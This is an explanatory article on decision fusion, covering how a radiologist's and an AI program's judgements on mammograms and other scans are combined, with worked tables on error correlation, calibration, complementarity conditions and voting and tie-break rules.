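# Decision fusion: combining human and computer judgements into one decision

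## What decision fusion is and the two places it can happen

Decision fusion combines two or more judgements of the same case into one decision. The judgements can come from people, sensors or computer programs, but much recent research concerns one person and one program. People and programs tend to make different mistakes, so a decision that draws on both may be right more often than either alone.

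In breast cancer screening, suppose a radiologist and a program read the same mammogram (an X-ray image of the breast), and somebody has to decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. The radiologist thinks the image is normal. The program gives the image a score of 62 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the clinic treats anything above 40 as a warning.

The clinic can keep the two readings separate. The radiologist records "normal" without seeing the computer's score. The clinic then compares the two answers, and because they differ, a second radiologist decides. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, reviewed 13 studies covering about a million screening examinations and found this set-up to be the most common. Another version omits the second radiologist and recalls the woman if either reading is abnormal.

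Alternatively, the clinic can show the radiologist the program's marks while she reads. She looks again at the suspicious area and decides whether to change her mind. Only her answer is recorded, so there is no second answer to compare it with. Two of the 13 studies worked this way.

In *outside combination*, the human judge answers without seeing the machine's answer, and a rule, a program or another person fuses the two. In an *advised decision*, one person sees the machine's answer and then makes the final decision.

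### Where the term comes from

The idea comes from engineering, where researchers wanted to combine reports from several sensors, such as radars, watching for the same target. Tenney and Sandell (1981), in *Detection with Distributed Sensors*, extended the classical statistics of detection to sensors in different places but did not work out how to combine the sensors' reports. Chair and Varshney (1986), in *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems*, supplied the best rule for combining them, a weighted sum of the sensors' yes and no answers. By 1987, the phrase "decision fusion" had appeared in a title.

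*Optimal Decision Fusion in Multiple Sensor Systems* (Thomopoulos, Viswanathan and Bougoulias, 1987) gives the reason for fusing decisions instead of raw measurements. The channel between the sensors and the *fusion centre* has limited capacity, so each sensor transmits only its own yes-or-no decision. The fusion centre combines these decisions into one.

Reducing each sensor's measurements to a yes-or-no answer discards information that the fusion centre could use. The paper calculates the effect for four identical sensors, each of which detects 95% of real targets and raises a false alarm 5% of the time. If the fusion centre declares a target when at least two sensors report one, it detects 99.95% of targets with false alarms 1.4% of the time, which is far better than any single sensor. With the raw measurements, it could detect 99.98% with false alarms only 0.1% of the time. The paper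 also proves that two identical sensors sending only yes-or-no answers detect no more targets than one sensor does at the same false-alarm rate. Improving on one sensor takes a third sensor, or extra bits that carry each sensor's confidence. Similarly, adding one equally good program may not improve on a radiologist working alone if both give only yes-or-no answers.

The definition also applies to people with little change. Vempaty, Varshney and colleagues (2017), in *Experiments and Models for Decision Fusion by Humans in Inference Networks*, use it for a set-up in which a person takes the place of the fusion centre.

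### Three roles

A fused decision involves three jobs: judging the case, combining the judgements, and owning the result, which means having the authority to issue it and answering for it afterwards. A person or a computer can do either of the first two, but the owner is normally a person. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond AI advice* that the law can hold a human expert to account but not an algorithm, and that the European AI Act calls for human oversight where the stakes are high.

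| Arrangement | Who judges the case | Who combines | Who owns the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second radiologist settles disagreements | First radiologist and program, separately | A rule if they agree, the second radiologist if they don't | The radiologists and the screening service |
| A formula merges the answers | Radiologist and program, separately | The formula | Whoever adopts its output |
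| The program's marks appear on the screen | Program, and a radiologist who sees its marks | The same radiologist | The same radiologist |
| The radiologist answers, then sees the marks | Radiologist and program, separately at first | The same radiologist | The same radiologist |
| A person works only from others' reports | Other people or machines | That person | That person |

In outside combination, someone or something other than the two original judges combines their judgements. When the computer instead advises a person, that person judges the case, combines the two judgements and owns the decision. This difference affects how independent the human's judgement is, what information the combiner has, and whether anyone can check how much weight each judgement received.

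Outside combination starts from two separate opinions, because the radiologist hasn't seen the program's score and can't be swayed by it. A radiologist who sees the score before deciding may not form a separate opinion. Theorists often make the stronger assumption of *conditional independence*, which means that once the true state of the case is fixed, the human's answer carries no information about the machine's. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) adopts this as an idealised baseline for judges who have no access to each other's output. Keeping the judges apart doesn't guarantee conditional independence, because the same case can be hard for both. For example, the radiologist and the program may both miss a tumour hidden in dense tissue.

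The advised person has an advantage in information. An outside combiner may receive only two yes-or-no answers, whereas the advised radiologist has both the mammogram and the program's output. Engineers studied the same contrast between a *parallel* network, in which every sensor reports to a fusion centre, and a *tandem* network, in which the first sensor reports to the second and the second decides. *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors* (Viswanathan and Varshney, 1997) shows that with two sensors the best tandem network is at least as good as the best parallel one. The tandem network can match the parallel one because its second sensor can form a preliminary answer from its own observation, exactly as it would in the parallel network, and then apply the fusion centre's rule to that answer and the one it has received.

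Taken at face value, the theorem implies that an advised person should never do worse than an outside rule that uses the same two judgements. If advised people do worse, the cause must be how they use the information, not a lack of it. But the theorem assumes that the second sensor has a preliminary answer unaffected by the message it receives, and a person who saw the score first may have no such answer to go back to. The theorem also covers only two sensors, so the guarantee no longer applies if a clinic adds a second radiologist as a third judge.

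Anyone can read the weights in a formula, but not the weights in a person's head. Campagner and colleagues write the final decision as a function of the human's answer and the machine's answer. They let that function vary with the situation, including the combiner's state of mind, and accept that a complete description of it may not exist. In *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022) treat a person's reliance on a program as a hidden quantity that researchers have to infer with a statistical model.

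Researchers usually observe reliance through the *judge–advisor* set-up, which psychologists first used to study advice between people. The judge is the person who makes the final decision, and the advisor only offers input. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) follows the standard sequence. Participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then saw an AI prediction with an explanation, and answered again. The difference between the two answers shows how far the advice moved them. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) explains that researchers can also use the first, unaided answer to calculate how well the best possible combination of the human and AI predictions would have performed, and compare the person's performance with that.

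Tejeda and colleagues object that people outside the laboratory usually get the advice without having to commit to an answer first.

### Mixed forms

Asking people for an answer before they see the computer's is useful for measurement, but it also changes how they use the advice. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in X-rays of dogs. Some saw the program's output together with the image, and others saw it only after entering a provisional diagnosis. Those who entered a diagnosis first agreed with the program less often, whether it was right or wrong. This two-step version is still an advised decision, since the same person has the last word, but it also records an independent human judgement that a hospital could feed to an outside rule.

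In the experiment by Vempaty and colleagues, the combiners did not judge the original case themselves. One group of students studied a list of words and then tried to recognise them among new ones. A second group, who never saw the list, had to decide whether each word had been on it. They were given the answers of 2, 5, 10 or 20 members of the first group, along with each member's accuracy and tendency to say yes. This is outside combination with a human combiner. Unlike a formula, people given the same information did not all reach the same decision.

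Hospitals also use hybrids. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) describes a German screening unit where two radiologists and a program each read every mammogram. A case goes to a consensus conference if either radiologist finds it suspicious or the program gives it the top risk score. The conference is separate from the original readings, but if its members know who or what flagged the case, they are taking advice themselves. The Swedish MASAI trial, one of the studies in the review by Sossavi and colleagues, used a program's score to allocate work, assigning either one or two radiologists to each mammogram. It then used the program to advise them by showing them its marks in the higher-risk cases.

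### Accuracy, errors, confidence and sensitivity

*Accuracy*, the share of cases in which a judge is right, is easy to understand but sometimes misleading. In the American test set of *Evaluation of Combined Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Assessment to Interpret Screening Mammograms* (Schaffter, Buist and colleagues, 2020), 1.1% of the 25,657 women had cancer. A program that called every mammogram normal would have been 98.9% accurate but would have missed every cancer. Screening studies therefore report separately the share of cancers caught and the share of healthy women correctly cleared.

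*Error correlation* is the extent to which the two judges are wrong on the same cases. Suppose a radiologist and a program are each right on 80 scans out of 100. The *ceiling* is the score they would reach together if the right answer were chosen whenever either of them gave it. If they are wrong on the same 20 scans, the ceiling is 80. If they are never wrong on the same scan, it is 100. If their errors are statistically independent, both are wrong on about 4 scans, so the ceiling is about 96. *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (2022) makes the same point about decision aids, that an aid whose errors differ from human errors allows a higher ceiling than one whose errors resemble them.

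*Calibration* is the match between a judge's stated confidence and how often the judge is right. If a program attaches 80% confidence to 100 answers and about 80 of them are right, it is well calibrated at that level. Many scores that look like probabilities are not. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* used a program that rated mammograms from 0 to 100, with a cut-off of 40 because that matched the rate at which an average radiologist clears healthy women. A score of 40 did not mean a 40% chance of cancer. A combiner that weighs answers by confidence will give too much weight to an overconfident judge.

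*Sensitivity*, written d′ ("d-prime"), measures how well a judge separates two kinds of case, regardless of any leaning towards yes or no. (In medical papers, the word instead means the share of diseased patients a test catches.) The formula is d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. A radiologist who flags 84% of cancers and 16% of healthy scans has a d′ of about 2. So does a colleague who flags 50% of cancers and only 2.3% of healthy scans. They separate the two kinds of scan equally well, but the colleague requires stronger evidence before flagging one.

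Berger and colleagues apply d′ to advice. A hit is following the machine when it is right, and a false alarm is following it when it is wrong. Someone who accepts 60% of the right advice and 60% of the wrong advice has a d′ of zero, because whether they accept advice doesn't depend on whether it is right. People need the ability to tell right advice from wrong, called *discrimination of advice*, to do better than both the machine and their own unaided judgement. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (2013) made this argument with an example in which at least one of the person and the aid would find the right answer 88% of the time. The pair can approach that figure only if the person knows when to accept the aid's answer.

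### Better than whom?

Claims that a human and a machine "work better together" can mean several things. Campagner and colleagues separate them with a little notation, where X is the truth, H the human's answer, A the machine's answer and F the final decision:

- *Human augmentation*: Pr(F = X) > Pr(H = X). The fused decision is right more often than the human alone.
- *AI augmentation*: Pr(F = X) > Pr(A = X). It is right more often than the machine alone.
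- *Synergy*, or *complementarity*: both inequalities hold.

Suppose a doctor is right on 70 cases out of 100 and a program on 80. With the program's advice, the doctor corrects 12 of her errors but abandons 5 correct answers, so she is right on 77. The advice improved her accuracy by seven percentage points, but the patients would have done better with the program alone. Where the law or the patients require a doctor, the comparison with the unaided doctor may be the relevant one, but it doesn't establish complementarity.

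Schaffter and colleagues used a statistical formula to combine the scores of eight algorithms with the radiologist's decision, coded as 1 (recall) or 0 (no recall). When each method caught 85.9% of the cancers, the formula correctly cleared 92.0% of the healthy women, compared with 90.5% for the radiologists alone and 76.1% for the algorithms alone. They applied the formula to stored readings, so no radiologist saw a score and no woman's care depended on the result.

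The outcome also depended on whether the researchers compared the formula with one radiologist or two. On Swedish data, the formula again beat a single radiologist. But in Sweden, two radiologists read each mammogram and reach a consensus, and that consensus cleared 98.5% of healthy women without any algorithm. Adding the algorithms lowered this to 98.1%. The researchers suspect that the formula gave the consensus too little weight because they had trained it on the decisions of single radiologists.

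## Checking whether the pair can beat its better member

A hospital can check whether a radiologist's and a program's judgements are worth combining before it chooses a method. It needs past cases with known outcomes, and the radiologist's and the program's own answers for each.

### The four-cell table

Suppose the hospital has 100 such scans. The radiologist was right on 80 and the program on 70. Sorting the scans by who was right gives four cells:

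| | Program right | Program wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Radiologist right** | 56 | 24 |
| **Radiologist wrong** | 14 | 6 |

Both were wrong on 6 scans, so the ceiling is 94. They disagreed on 38 scans (24 + 14), and because the question has only two answers, one of them was right each time. If the combiner accepts every answer they agree on, its score depends only on how it settles those 38:

correct decisions = 56 + 38 × (share of disagreements settled correctly)

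Always siding with the radiologist is right in 24 of the 38 disagreements (63%) and gives the same score as hers, 80. To beat her, the combiner has to pick the right side in more than 24 of them.

The two accuracy figures don't determine the table. With the same accuracies, the ceiling could be as low as 80, if the program failed on every scan the radiologist got wrong, or as high as 100, if they never failed on the same scan.

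A high ceiling doesn't prove there is much to gain, either. If coin flips replaced the program, they would be right on about half of the 20 cases the radiologist gets wrong. That would put the ceiling at about 90, but nobody could use the coin flips to tell which cases those were.

Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, adopts the ceiling as the standard that a human–AI pair must beat. He proves that no rule that always selects one of the two answers can beat it, which makes his standard much stricter than beating the better member. A pair can beat the ceiling, however, with an answer that neither member gave at first. If the true value is 50 and the two forecasts are 40 and 60, their average is better than both. A doctor who looks at a scan again may also find the right answer after both first answers were wrong.

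Two human-algorithm pairs with the same average accuracies can get very different results from combining their judgements. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi, 2022) illustrates this with three scenarios, each with two equally common types of case. In all three, the human's average loss (a penalty for errors, so lower is better) is 0.75 and the algorithm's is 0.50.

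| Scenario | Human's loss on types 1 and 2 | Algorithm's loss on types 1 and 2 | Weight on the human for types 1 and 2 | Combined loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 and 0.50 | 0.35 and 0.65 | 90% and 10% | 0.79 |
| 2 | 1.00 and 0.50 | 0.35 and 0.65 | 25% and 75% | 0.53 |
| 3 | 1.15 and 0.35 | 0.20 and 0.80 | 25% and 75% | 0.45 |

In scenario 1, the combiner trusts the human on the cases where the human is worse, and does worse than either judge alone. In scenario 2, it reverses this mistake but still does worse than the algorithm. It beats both judges only in scenario 3, because their strengths differ more between the two types of case. If one judge is at least as good as the other on every type of case, a combiner whose loss on each type lies between the two judges' losses can't beat that judge.

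### Why two yes-or-no answers are not enough

For the 100 scans, we assume that the combiner receives only "cancer" or "no cancer" from each judge, and that each judge's errors are symmetric, meaning that the judge is as likely to miss a cancer as to raise a false alarm. The numbers in the table are what independent errors would produce (0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and so on).

When the answers agree, the combiner has no basis for overruling them. When they differ, the radiologist is right in 24 cases and the program in 14, but the combiner has no information that separates the 24 from the 14. Its best option is to use the radiologist's answer every time, which scores 80. Tossing a coin would score about 75, the average of the two judges' scores.

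Weighting the votes doesn't help. The best weight for an independent judge with accuracy p is log(p / (1 − p)), which is 1.39 for the radiologist and 0.85 for the program. Because the radiologist's weight is larger, the weighted decision always matches the radiologist's vote. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) gives the general calculation for two judges with accuracies p₁ > p₂ > 0.5. The weighted vote is right with probability p₁p₂ + p₁(1 − p₂), which equals p₁.

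The symmetry assumption matters. Suppose half the scans show cancer, and each of two independent judges catches 90% of the cancers but clears only 60% of the healthy scans. Each judge is 75% accurate. Reporting cancer only if both judges do catches 81% of the cancers and clears 84% of the healthy scans, for an accuracy of 82.5%. This rule improves accuracy because the judges' disagreements come more often from a false alarm than from a missed cancer.

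With symmetric errors, the combiner needs something else to separate the 24 disagreements in which the radiologist is right from the 14 in which the program is right. Graded confidence could do this. Suppose the radiologist was unsure in 14 of the 38 disagreements, and the program was right in 9 of those. Switching to the program whenever she is unsure corrects 9 of her errors and introduces 5 new ones, which raises the score to 84. Knowledge of the case could help in the same way, for example if the 14 scans on which the program replaces her were instead those of dense tissue, where the program does better.

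A third judge can also help by settling the disagreements. A second radiologist who is 80% accurate and independent of the first two judges would get about 30 of the 38 right, raising the score to about 86. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) found in *The hybrid confirmation tree* that this tie-break rule can beat both the machine alone and a majority vote of three humans when human and machine are similarly accurate. When they modelled strong correlations among the humans and between the humans and the machine, the rule did not beat both alternatives at any combination of accuracies.

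### Calibrated probabilities come with no guarantee

In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) asked whether any rule for combining the probabilities reported by two perfectly calibrated judges could guarantee a gain. They call a rule *reliable* if it never does worse than the less accurate judge, whatever the set of cases. They proved that even to meet this low standard, a rule must always follow the same judge, except where the other is completely certain.

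Their proof constructs cases on which any other rule fails. These 18 scans follow their recipe, for a rule that averages the two probabilities and reports cancer if the average exceeds 50%:

| Number of scans | Truth | Radiologist's probability of cancer | Program's probability of cancer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Healthy | 33% | 75% | 54% |
| 1 | Cancer | 33% | 100% | 67% |
| 6 | Cancer | 100% | 75% | 88% |
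| 2 | Healthy | 75% | 33% | 54% |
| 1 | Cancer | 100% | 33% | 67% |
| 6 | Cancer | 75% | 100% | 88% |

Both judges are calibrated. The radiologist, for example, rates three scans at 33%, and one of them shows cancer. She rates eight at 75%, and six of those do. Each judge alone is right on 15 of the 18 scans. The average is right on only 14, because it classifies all four healthy scans as cancer. Following the more confident judge on each scan gives the same four errors.

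The rule fails because calibration describes each judge separately. The program's 75% is accurate across the eight scans it rates at that level, but the ones the radiologist puts at 33% are all healthy. A hospital that compared the two judges' past answers scan by scan could learn this pattern and get all 18 right.

Peng and colleagues identify such joint records as one of two ways to get a guarantee. The other is independent errors, which allow a majority of better-than-chance voters to beat a single voter. Nobody can promise that a person and a program will err independently, so Peng and colleagues recommend collecting the records.

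The exception for certainty allows a modest form of collaboration. If the radiologist decides every case except those where the program is certain, the program corrects one of her errors and the score becomes 16. A confidence of 95% wouldn't justify the same rule, because the program's accuracy may be far from 95% in the cases where the radiologist disagrees.

The theorem rules out only a guarantee that covers every possible set of cases, so a hospital may still find that averaging works on its own scans. The proof also applies only to yes-or-no decisions scored by accuracy, and to rules with no random element. If the score is instead the squared error of the probabilities, the plain average never does worse than the worse judge.

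Joint records have limits too. In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied systems that learn from such records which judge should handle each case. The system must divide the cases finely enough to find where each judge is better, and the more expert the human is, the finer the division must be. If a doctor relies on something the system can't observe, such as a conversation with the patient, the system may never be able to find the cases where the doctor is better.

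### When each judge corrects the other

The conditions so far concern what a combiner could achieve. When a person gives an answer, sees the machine's answer and then makes a final decision, researchers can also count what the combiner did. Campagner and colleagues record, in order, whether the human's first answer, the machine's answer and the final decision were right (1) or wrong (0), which gives eight possible patterns. The table shows how often each occurred in two of their clinical studies.

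| Pattern | What happened | Their name for it | Spinal X-rays | Knee MRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | Both wrong, final wrong | Detrimental reliance | 4 | 82 |
| 001 | Both wrong, final right | Beneficial under-reliance | 10 | 1 |
| 010 | Human wrongly overrode the machine | Detrimental self-reliance | 9 | 238 |
| 011 | Human rightly switched to the machine | Beneficial over-reliance | 38 | 46 |
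| 100 | Human wrongly switched to the machine | Detrimental over-reliance | 5 | 21 |
| 101 | Human rightly overrode the machine | Beneficial self-reliance | 45 | 202 |
| 110 | Both right, final wrong | Detrimental under-reliance | 16 | 11 |
| 111 | Both right, final right | Beneficial reliance | 161 | 947 |

They define two conditions:

- *Human correction*: Pr(101) > Pr(010). When the final decision keeps the human's answer against the machine's, it is right more often than wrong.
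- *Algorithmic correction*: Pr(011) > Pr(100). When the final decision switches to the machine's answer, it is right more often than wrong.

Theorem 1 assumes that whenever the human and machine agree, the final decision is their shared answer. Under that assumption, complementarity occurs if and only if both conditions hold. This is because the final decision differs from the machine's answer only when the human overrides the machine, so the gain over the machine is Pr(101) − Pr(010). Likewise, the gain over the human is Pr(011) − Pr(100).

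Real people sometimes depart from an answer that they and the machine share. Theorem 4 allows for this. Let L be the net loss from abandoning shared answers, which is Pr(110) − Pr(001). Complementarity then occurs if and only if each of the two gains is larger than L:

- gain over the machine: Pr(101) − Pr(010) > L
- gain over the human: Pr(011) − Pr(100) > L

Both theorems show where a gain or loss came from, and neither needs assumptions about independence or psychology. However, they can't predict whether a new pair will succeed.

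In the X-ray study, orthopaedists looked for spinal fractures with the help of a real AI system. The doctors' first answers were right in 227 of 288 decisions (79%), and the system's were right in 224 (78%). When the two disagreed, the doctors kept their own answer 54 times and were right 45 times, a net gain of 36 over the system. They switched to the system's answer 43 times and were right 38 times, a net gain of 33 over their first answers. When the two agreed, the doctors changed 16 correct answers and corrected 10 wrong ones, a net loss of 6. The final decisions were right in 254 cases (88%), which is 30 more than the system (36 − 6) and 27 more than the unaided doctors (33 − 6).

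The knee study used a simulated AI system. The radiologists were right in 76% of 1,548 decisions before they saw its answer, and the system was right in 80%. When the two disagreed, the radiologists kept their own answer 440 times and were right 202 times, 36 fewer than the system. They switched to the system's answer 67 times and were right 46 times, a net gain of 25 over their first answers. They also abandoned some answers they had shared with the system, for a net loss of 10. Their final decisions were right 77% of the time, with 15 more correct than their first answers but 46 fewer than the system.

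In both studies, the ceiling was about 95% and the errors were nearly uncorrelated, so the two groups of doctors had almost the same opportunity to improve before they made their final decisions. The orthopaedists settled 86% of their disagreements with the system correctly, compared with 49% for the radiologists.

These figures call for some caution. Campagner and colleagues describe 7 orthopaedists reading 12 X-rays, which would make 84 decisions rather than 288, and 12 radiologists reading 120 MRI scans, which would make 1,440 rather than 1,548. With only 12 X-rays, the large gain could also depend on which images the researchers chose.

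### Seven clinical studies and the "dominance trap"

Three of the seven studies showed complementarity. In the table below, "needed" is the share of disagreements in which the more accurate judge was right, and "achieved" is the share in which the final decision was right. Both come from the published counts.

| Study | Human | Machine | Final | Ceiling | Needed | Achieved | Beat both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
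| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 95% | 56% | 49% | No |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 80% | 68% | 55% | No |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 95% | 52% | 86% | Yes |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 93% | 68% | 52% | No |
| Endoscopy, bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 90% | 57% | 56% | No |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 95% | 55% | 58% | Yes |
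| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 87% | 58% | 69% | Yes |

The final decisions were more accurate than the unaided clinicians in all seven studies. Algorithmic correction also held in all seven, so clinicians who switched to the machine's answer were usually right. Human correction failed in the four studies without complementarity. The machine was more accurate than the clinicians in those four studies and less accurate in the three with complementarity.

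Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap". They suggest that people can come to rely too heavily on a much stronger machine, which discourages them from correcting it. Their own counts don't fit that explanation well. In the four unsuccessful studies, the clinicians kept their own answer in 68% to 87% of disagreements, and most of those overrides were mistakes.

Part of the pattern is arithmetic, because a machine that is more accurate than the clinician is right in most of their disagreements. A clinician who overrode it at random would therefore be wrong more often than right. In the knee study, the radiologists' first answers were right in 44% of all disagreements and in 46% of those where they overrode the system, so they were barely better than chance at choosing when to override it. People need to be better at making that choice as the machine improves, whether or not it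 also makes them complacent.

The studies also differed in whether they used real or simulated AI systems. The X-ray and colorectal studies used real ones and both succeeded, while four of the five studies with simulated systems failed. Perhaps clinicians can recognise a real system's mistakes more easily than artificial ones. To test for a dominance trap, researchers would have to vary the machine's accuracy while keeping the clinicians and the cases the same, which this comparison doesn't do.

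### How much the errors may overlap

A hospital has no final decisions to count before it runs a trial, but it can calculate the error correlation from the four-cell table. If e_H and e_M are the two error rates, the correlation is

ρ = (share both wrong − e_H × e_M) / √(e_H(1 − e_H) × e_M(1 − e_M))

For the 100 scans, 6% is exactly 20% × 30%, so the correlation is zero. If the program had failed on every scan that the radiologist got wrong, the correlation would be 0.76.

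In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) worked out how overlap between two judges' evidence reduces the value of a second opinion. They model each judge's evidence as a signal plus normally distributed noise. Combining two equally good judges multiplies the signal-to-noise ratio by √(2 / (1 + r)), where r is the correlation between their evidence. If each judge is 75% accurate on a yes-or-no question, the best combination is about 83% accurate when r is 0, 79% when r is 0.4, and 75.6% when r is 0.9.

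They estimated r from 145 people and five image-recognition networks, which sorted noisy photographs into 16 categories. It was about 0.4 between a person and a network, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. A person may therefore gain more from pairing with a machine than with another person, even if the machine is somewhat less accurate. They compared mixed pairs with pairs of people and pairs of networks, but not with the better single judge.

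In May 2026, a paper proposed an exact limit for that harder comparison. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, consider any rule that uses the two judges' answers and their confidence. They state that such a rule can beat the better judge if and only if the error correlation is below a threshold ρ*. With a* for the higher accuracy, a₋ for the lower and e* for the smaller error rate, the threshold is

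ρ* ≈ e*(a₋ − a* + a*a₋) / (e_H × e_M)

The formula applies only when each judge's evidence follows a bell curve with the same spread for both kinds of case, and both judges are similarly accurate and only slightly better than chance. When both judges are just above 50% accurate, the threshold is about 0.5, roughly equal to their accuracy.

Guo and colleagues use "threshold equals accuracy" as a rule of thumb for judges who are 75% or 80% accurate, which is well outside that range. For two equal judges, their full formula gives a threshold above 1 once accuracy passes about 62%. A correlation can't be higher than 1, so above that accuracy the formula excludes nothing. They also write that near-perfect judges need almost uncorrelated errors, but a threshold that rises with accuracy implies the opposite. In the model of Steyvers and colleagues, two equal judges always gain from combining unless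 their evidence is perfectly correlated, although the gain may be tiny. Calling a gain "impossible" is therefore too strong, at least for equal judges.

The test data do support the weaker claim that pairs below the threshold gain more on average than pairs above it. Guo and colleagues compared 4,000 human–machine pairs on the same noisy photographs. The 2,153 pairs below the threshold gained 4.2 percentage points on average, while the 1,847 above it gained 0.3, which was not distinguishable from zero. Guo and colleagues divide the threshold by √(K − 1) for questions with K possible answers. With 16 categories this gives 0.19, close to the 0.20 they observed.

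When the pair's errors are highly correlated, there is good reason to expect little gain from combining their judgements. Low correlation makes a gain possible but doesn't guarantee it. In the knee study the correlation was about 0.04, and the radiologists still did worse than the machine.

The hospital may also lack the records to estimate how good the machine is, especially if the model is new. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, study a forecaster who knows her own accuracy and how closely the AI's forecasts resemble hers, but not how well the AI's forecasts track the truth. If she knew that too, she could benefit from any information the AI adds to her own. Without knowing this, she wants a rule that is sure to improve on her forecasts.

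A person can follow a rule that is guaranteed to improve on her own forecasts if the AI is at least somewhat informative and its errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated with hers. Under this rule, she adjusts her forecast slightly to reflect whatever information the AI's forecast adds to her own. If the errors are positively correlated, improvement is guaranteed only if the AI is informative enough, and her own forecasts noisy enough, to outweigh the correlation.

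Byun and Wilder compared human forecasts with those of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025. The correlation between their errors was 0.96 on a general forecasting benchmark and 0.22 when predicting the results of 43 social science experiments. Instructing the model to reason as a contrarian lowered these correlations to 0.50 and −0.34. On the experiments, where the correlation became negative, the cautious rule reduced the squared error by about 6% compared with the best forecast based on the human's answer alone. On the general benchmark, where the correlation stayed positive, it reduced the error by less than 1%.

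## Combining by a fixed rule: votes, tie-breaks and averages

A hospital with no records of past cases can still combine a radiologist's answer with a program's by using a rule fixed in advance. It can take a vote, ask a second human to settle disagreements, or average the two judges' ratings. These rules aren't fitted to data, so a small or unusual sample can't distort them, but they also don't adjust if one judge turns out to be much better than the other.

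### Both must say yes, or either may

With two yes-or-no answers, the hospital can recall a woman only if both judges find her mammogram suspicious, or it can recall her if either does. Companies face the same choice when they decide how many managers must approve a project. Berger and colleagues trace the analysis of this choice to the economists Raaj Kumar Sah and Joseph Stiglitz, who in 1986 called the stricter arrangement a *hierarchy* and the looser one a *polyarchy*.

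*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* provides realistic inputs for a calculation. The radiologists in that study caught 84.3% of the cancers on average and correctly cleared 84.5% of the healthy women. The program caught 83.6% and cleared 71.5%. Suppose that 60 women in 10,000 have cancer and that the two judges err independently:

| Rule | Cancers caught, out of 60 | Healthy women recalled, out of 9,940 |
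|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 51 | 1,540 |
| Program alone | 50 | 2,830 |
| Both must say yes | 42 | 440 |
| Either may say yes | 58 | 3,930 |

Compared with the radiologist alone, the "either may say yes" rule finds about 8 more cancers but recalls about 2,400 more healthy women, or roughly 300 for each extra cancer found. The "both must say yes" rule recalls about 1,100 fewer healthy women but misses about 8 more cancers, or roughly 130 fewer recalls for each cancer missed. A hospital should therefore choose the looser rule if it would accept more than 300 false alarms to find one more cancer, the stricter rule if it would accept fewer than 130, and the radiologist's judgement alone if its limit falls in between.

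These false-alarm rates are far higher than in real screening, because the researchers used a test set with many more cancers than usual. In the Swedish MASAI trial, radiologists recalled only about 2% of women, according to the review *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*. The direction of the trade-off is the same whatever the false-alarm rate.

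A radiologist could make much the same trade-off without a program by flagging more or fewer scans. A fair comparison therefore uses d′, which measures how well she and the pair each separate cancers from healthy scans. Her d′ is about 2.0, and the pair's is about 2.2 under either rule. Most of the change in the table comes from changing the threshold for flagging a scan, and only a little comes from the second opinion.

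That small gain also depends on the errors being independent. If they are, both judges miss the same cancer 2.6% of the time. If they instead both missed the same 8% of cancers, "either may say yes" would catch 92% of cancers instead of 97%. "Both must say yes" would catch 76% instead of 70%, because the judges would also find more of the same cancers. The two rules' catch rates always add up to the sum of the judges' own rates, so more shared misses raise the second rule's rate by as much as they lower the first's.

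The looser rule suits a first stage where a yes leads to a second look rather than an immediate recall. The German unit that Lehnen and colleagues studied uses it to choose cases for its consensus conference, and limits the extra work by counting only the program's top risk score as a yes. The stricter rule suits decisions where a false yes is the worse mistake. Berger and colleagues give investments as an example.

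### The tie-break rule

Two bare votes with symmetric errors can't beat the better judge, so the tie-break rule adds a third judge, but only when needed:

1. A human and a machine judge the case separately.
2. If they agree, their answer is final.
3. If they disagree, a second human judges the case, and that answer is final.

The final answer can be right in three ways. The first human and the machine may both be right, the two humans may be right against the machine, or the machine and the second human may be right against the first. Let pH be the accuracy of each human and pM the accuracy of the machine. If all three judge independently, the rule's accuracy is

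pH·pM + pH²(1 − pM) + pH(1 − pH)pM

Suppose humans are right 75% of the time and a machine is right 80% of the time. In 400 cases, the first human and the machine are both right on 240, both wrong on 20, and disagree on 140. The human is right on 60 of the disagreements and the machine on 80. A second human decides these cases and is right on three quarters of each group, which adds 45 and 60 correct answers. The combined decisions are right in 345 of the 400 cases, or about 86%, compared with 80% for the machine alone and 84% for a majority vote of three such humans.

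It also takes less work than the human vote. The second human is needed in 140 of the 400 cases, so the average case takes 1.35 human judgements. A three-person vote takes 2.375 even if the third person judges only when the first two disagree, so this method needs 43% fewer.

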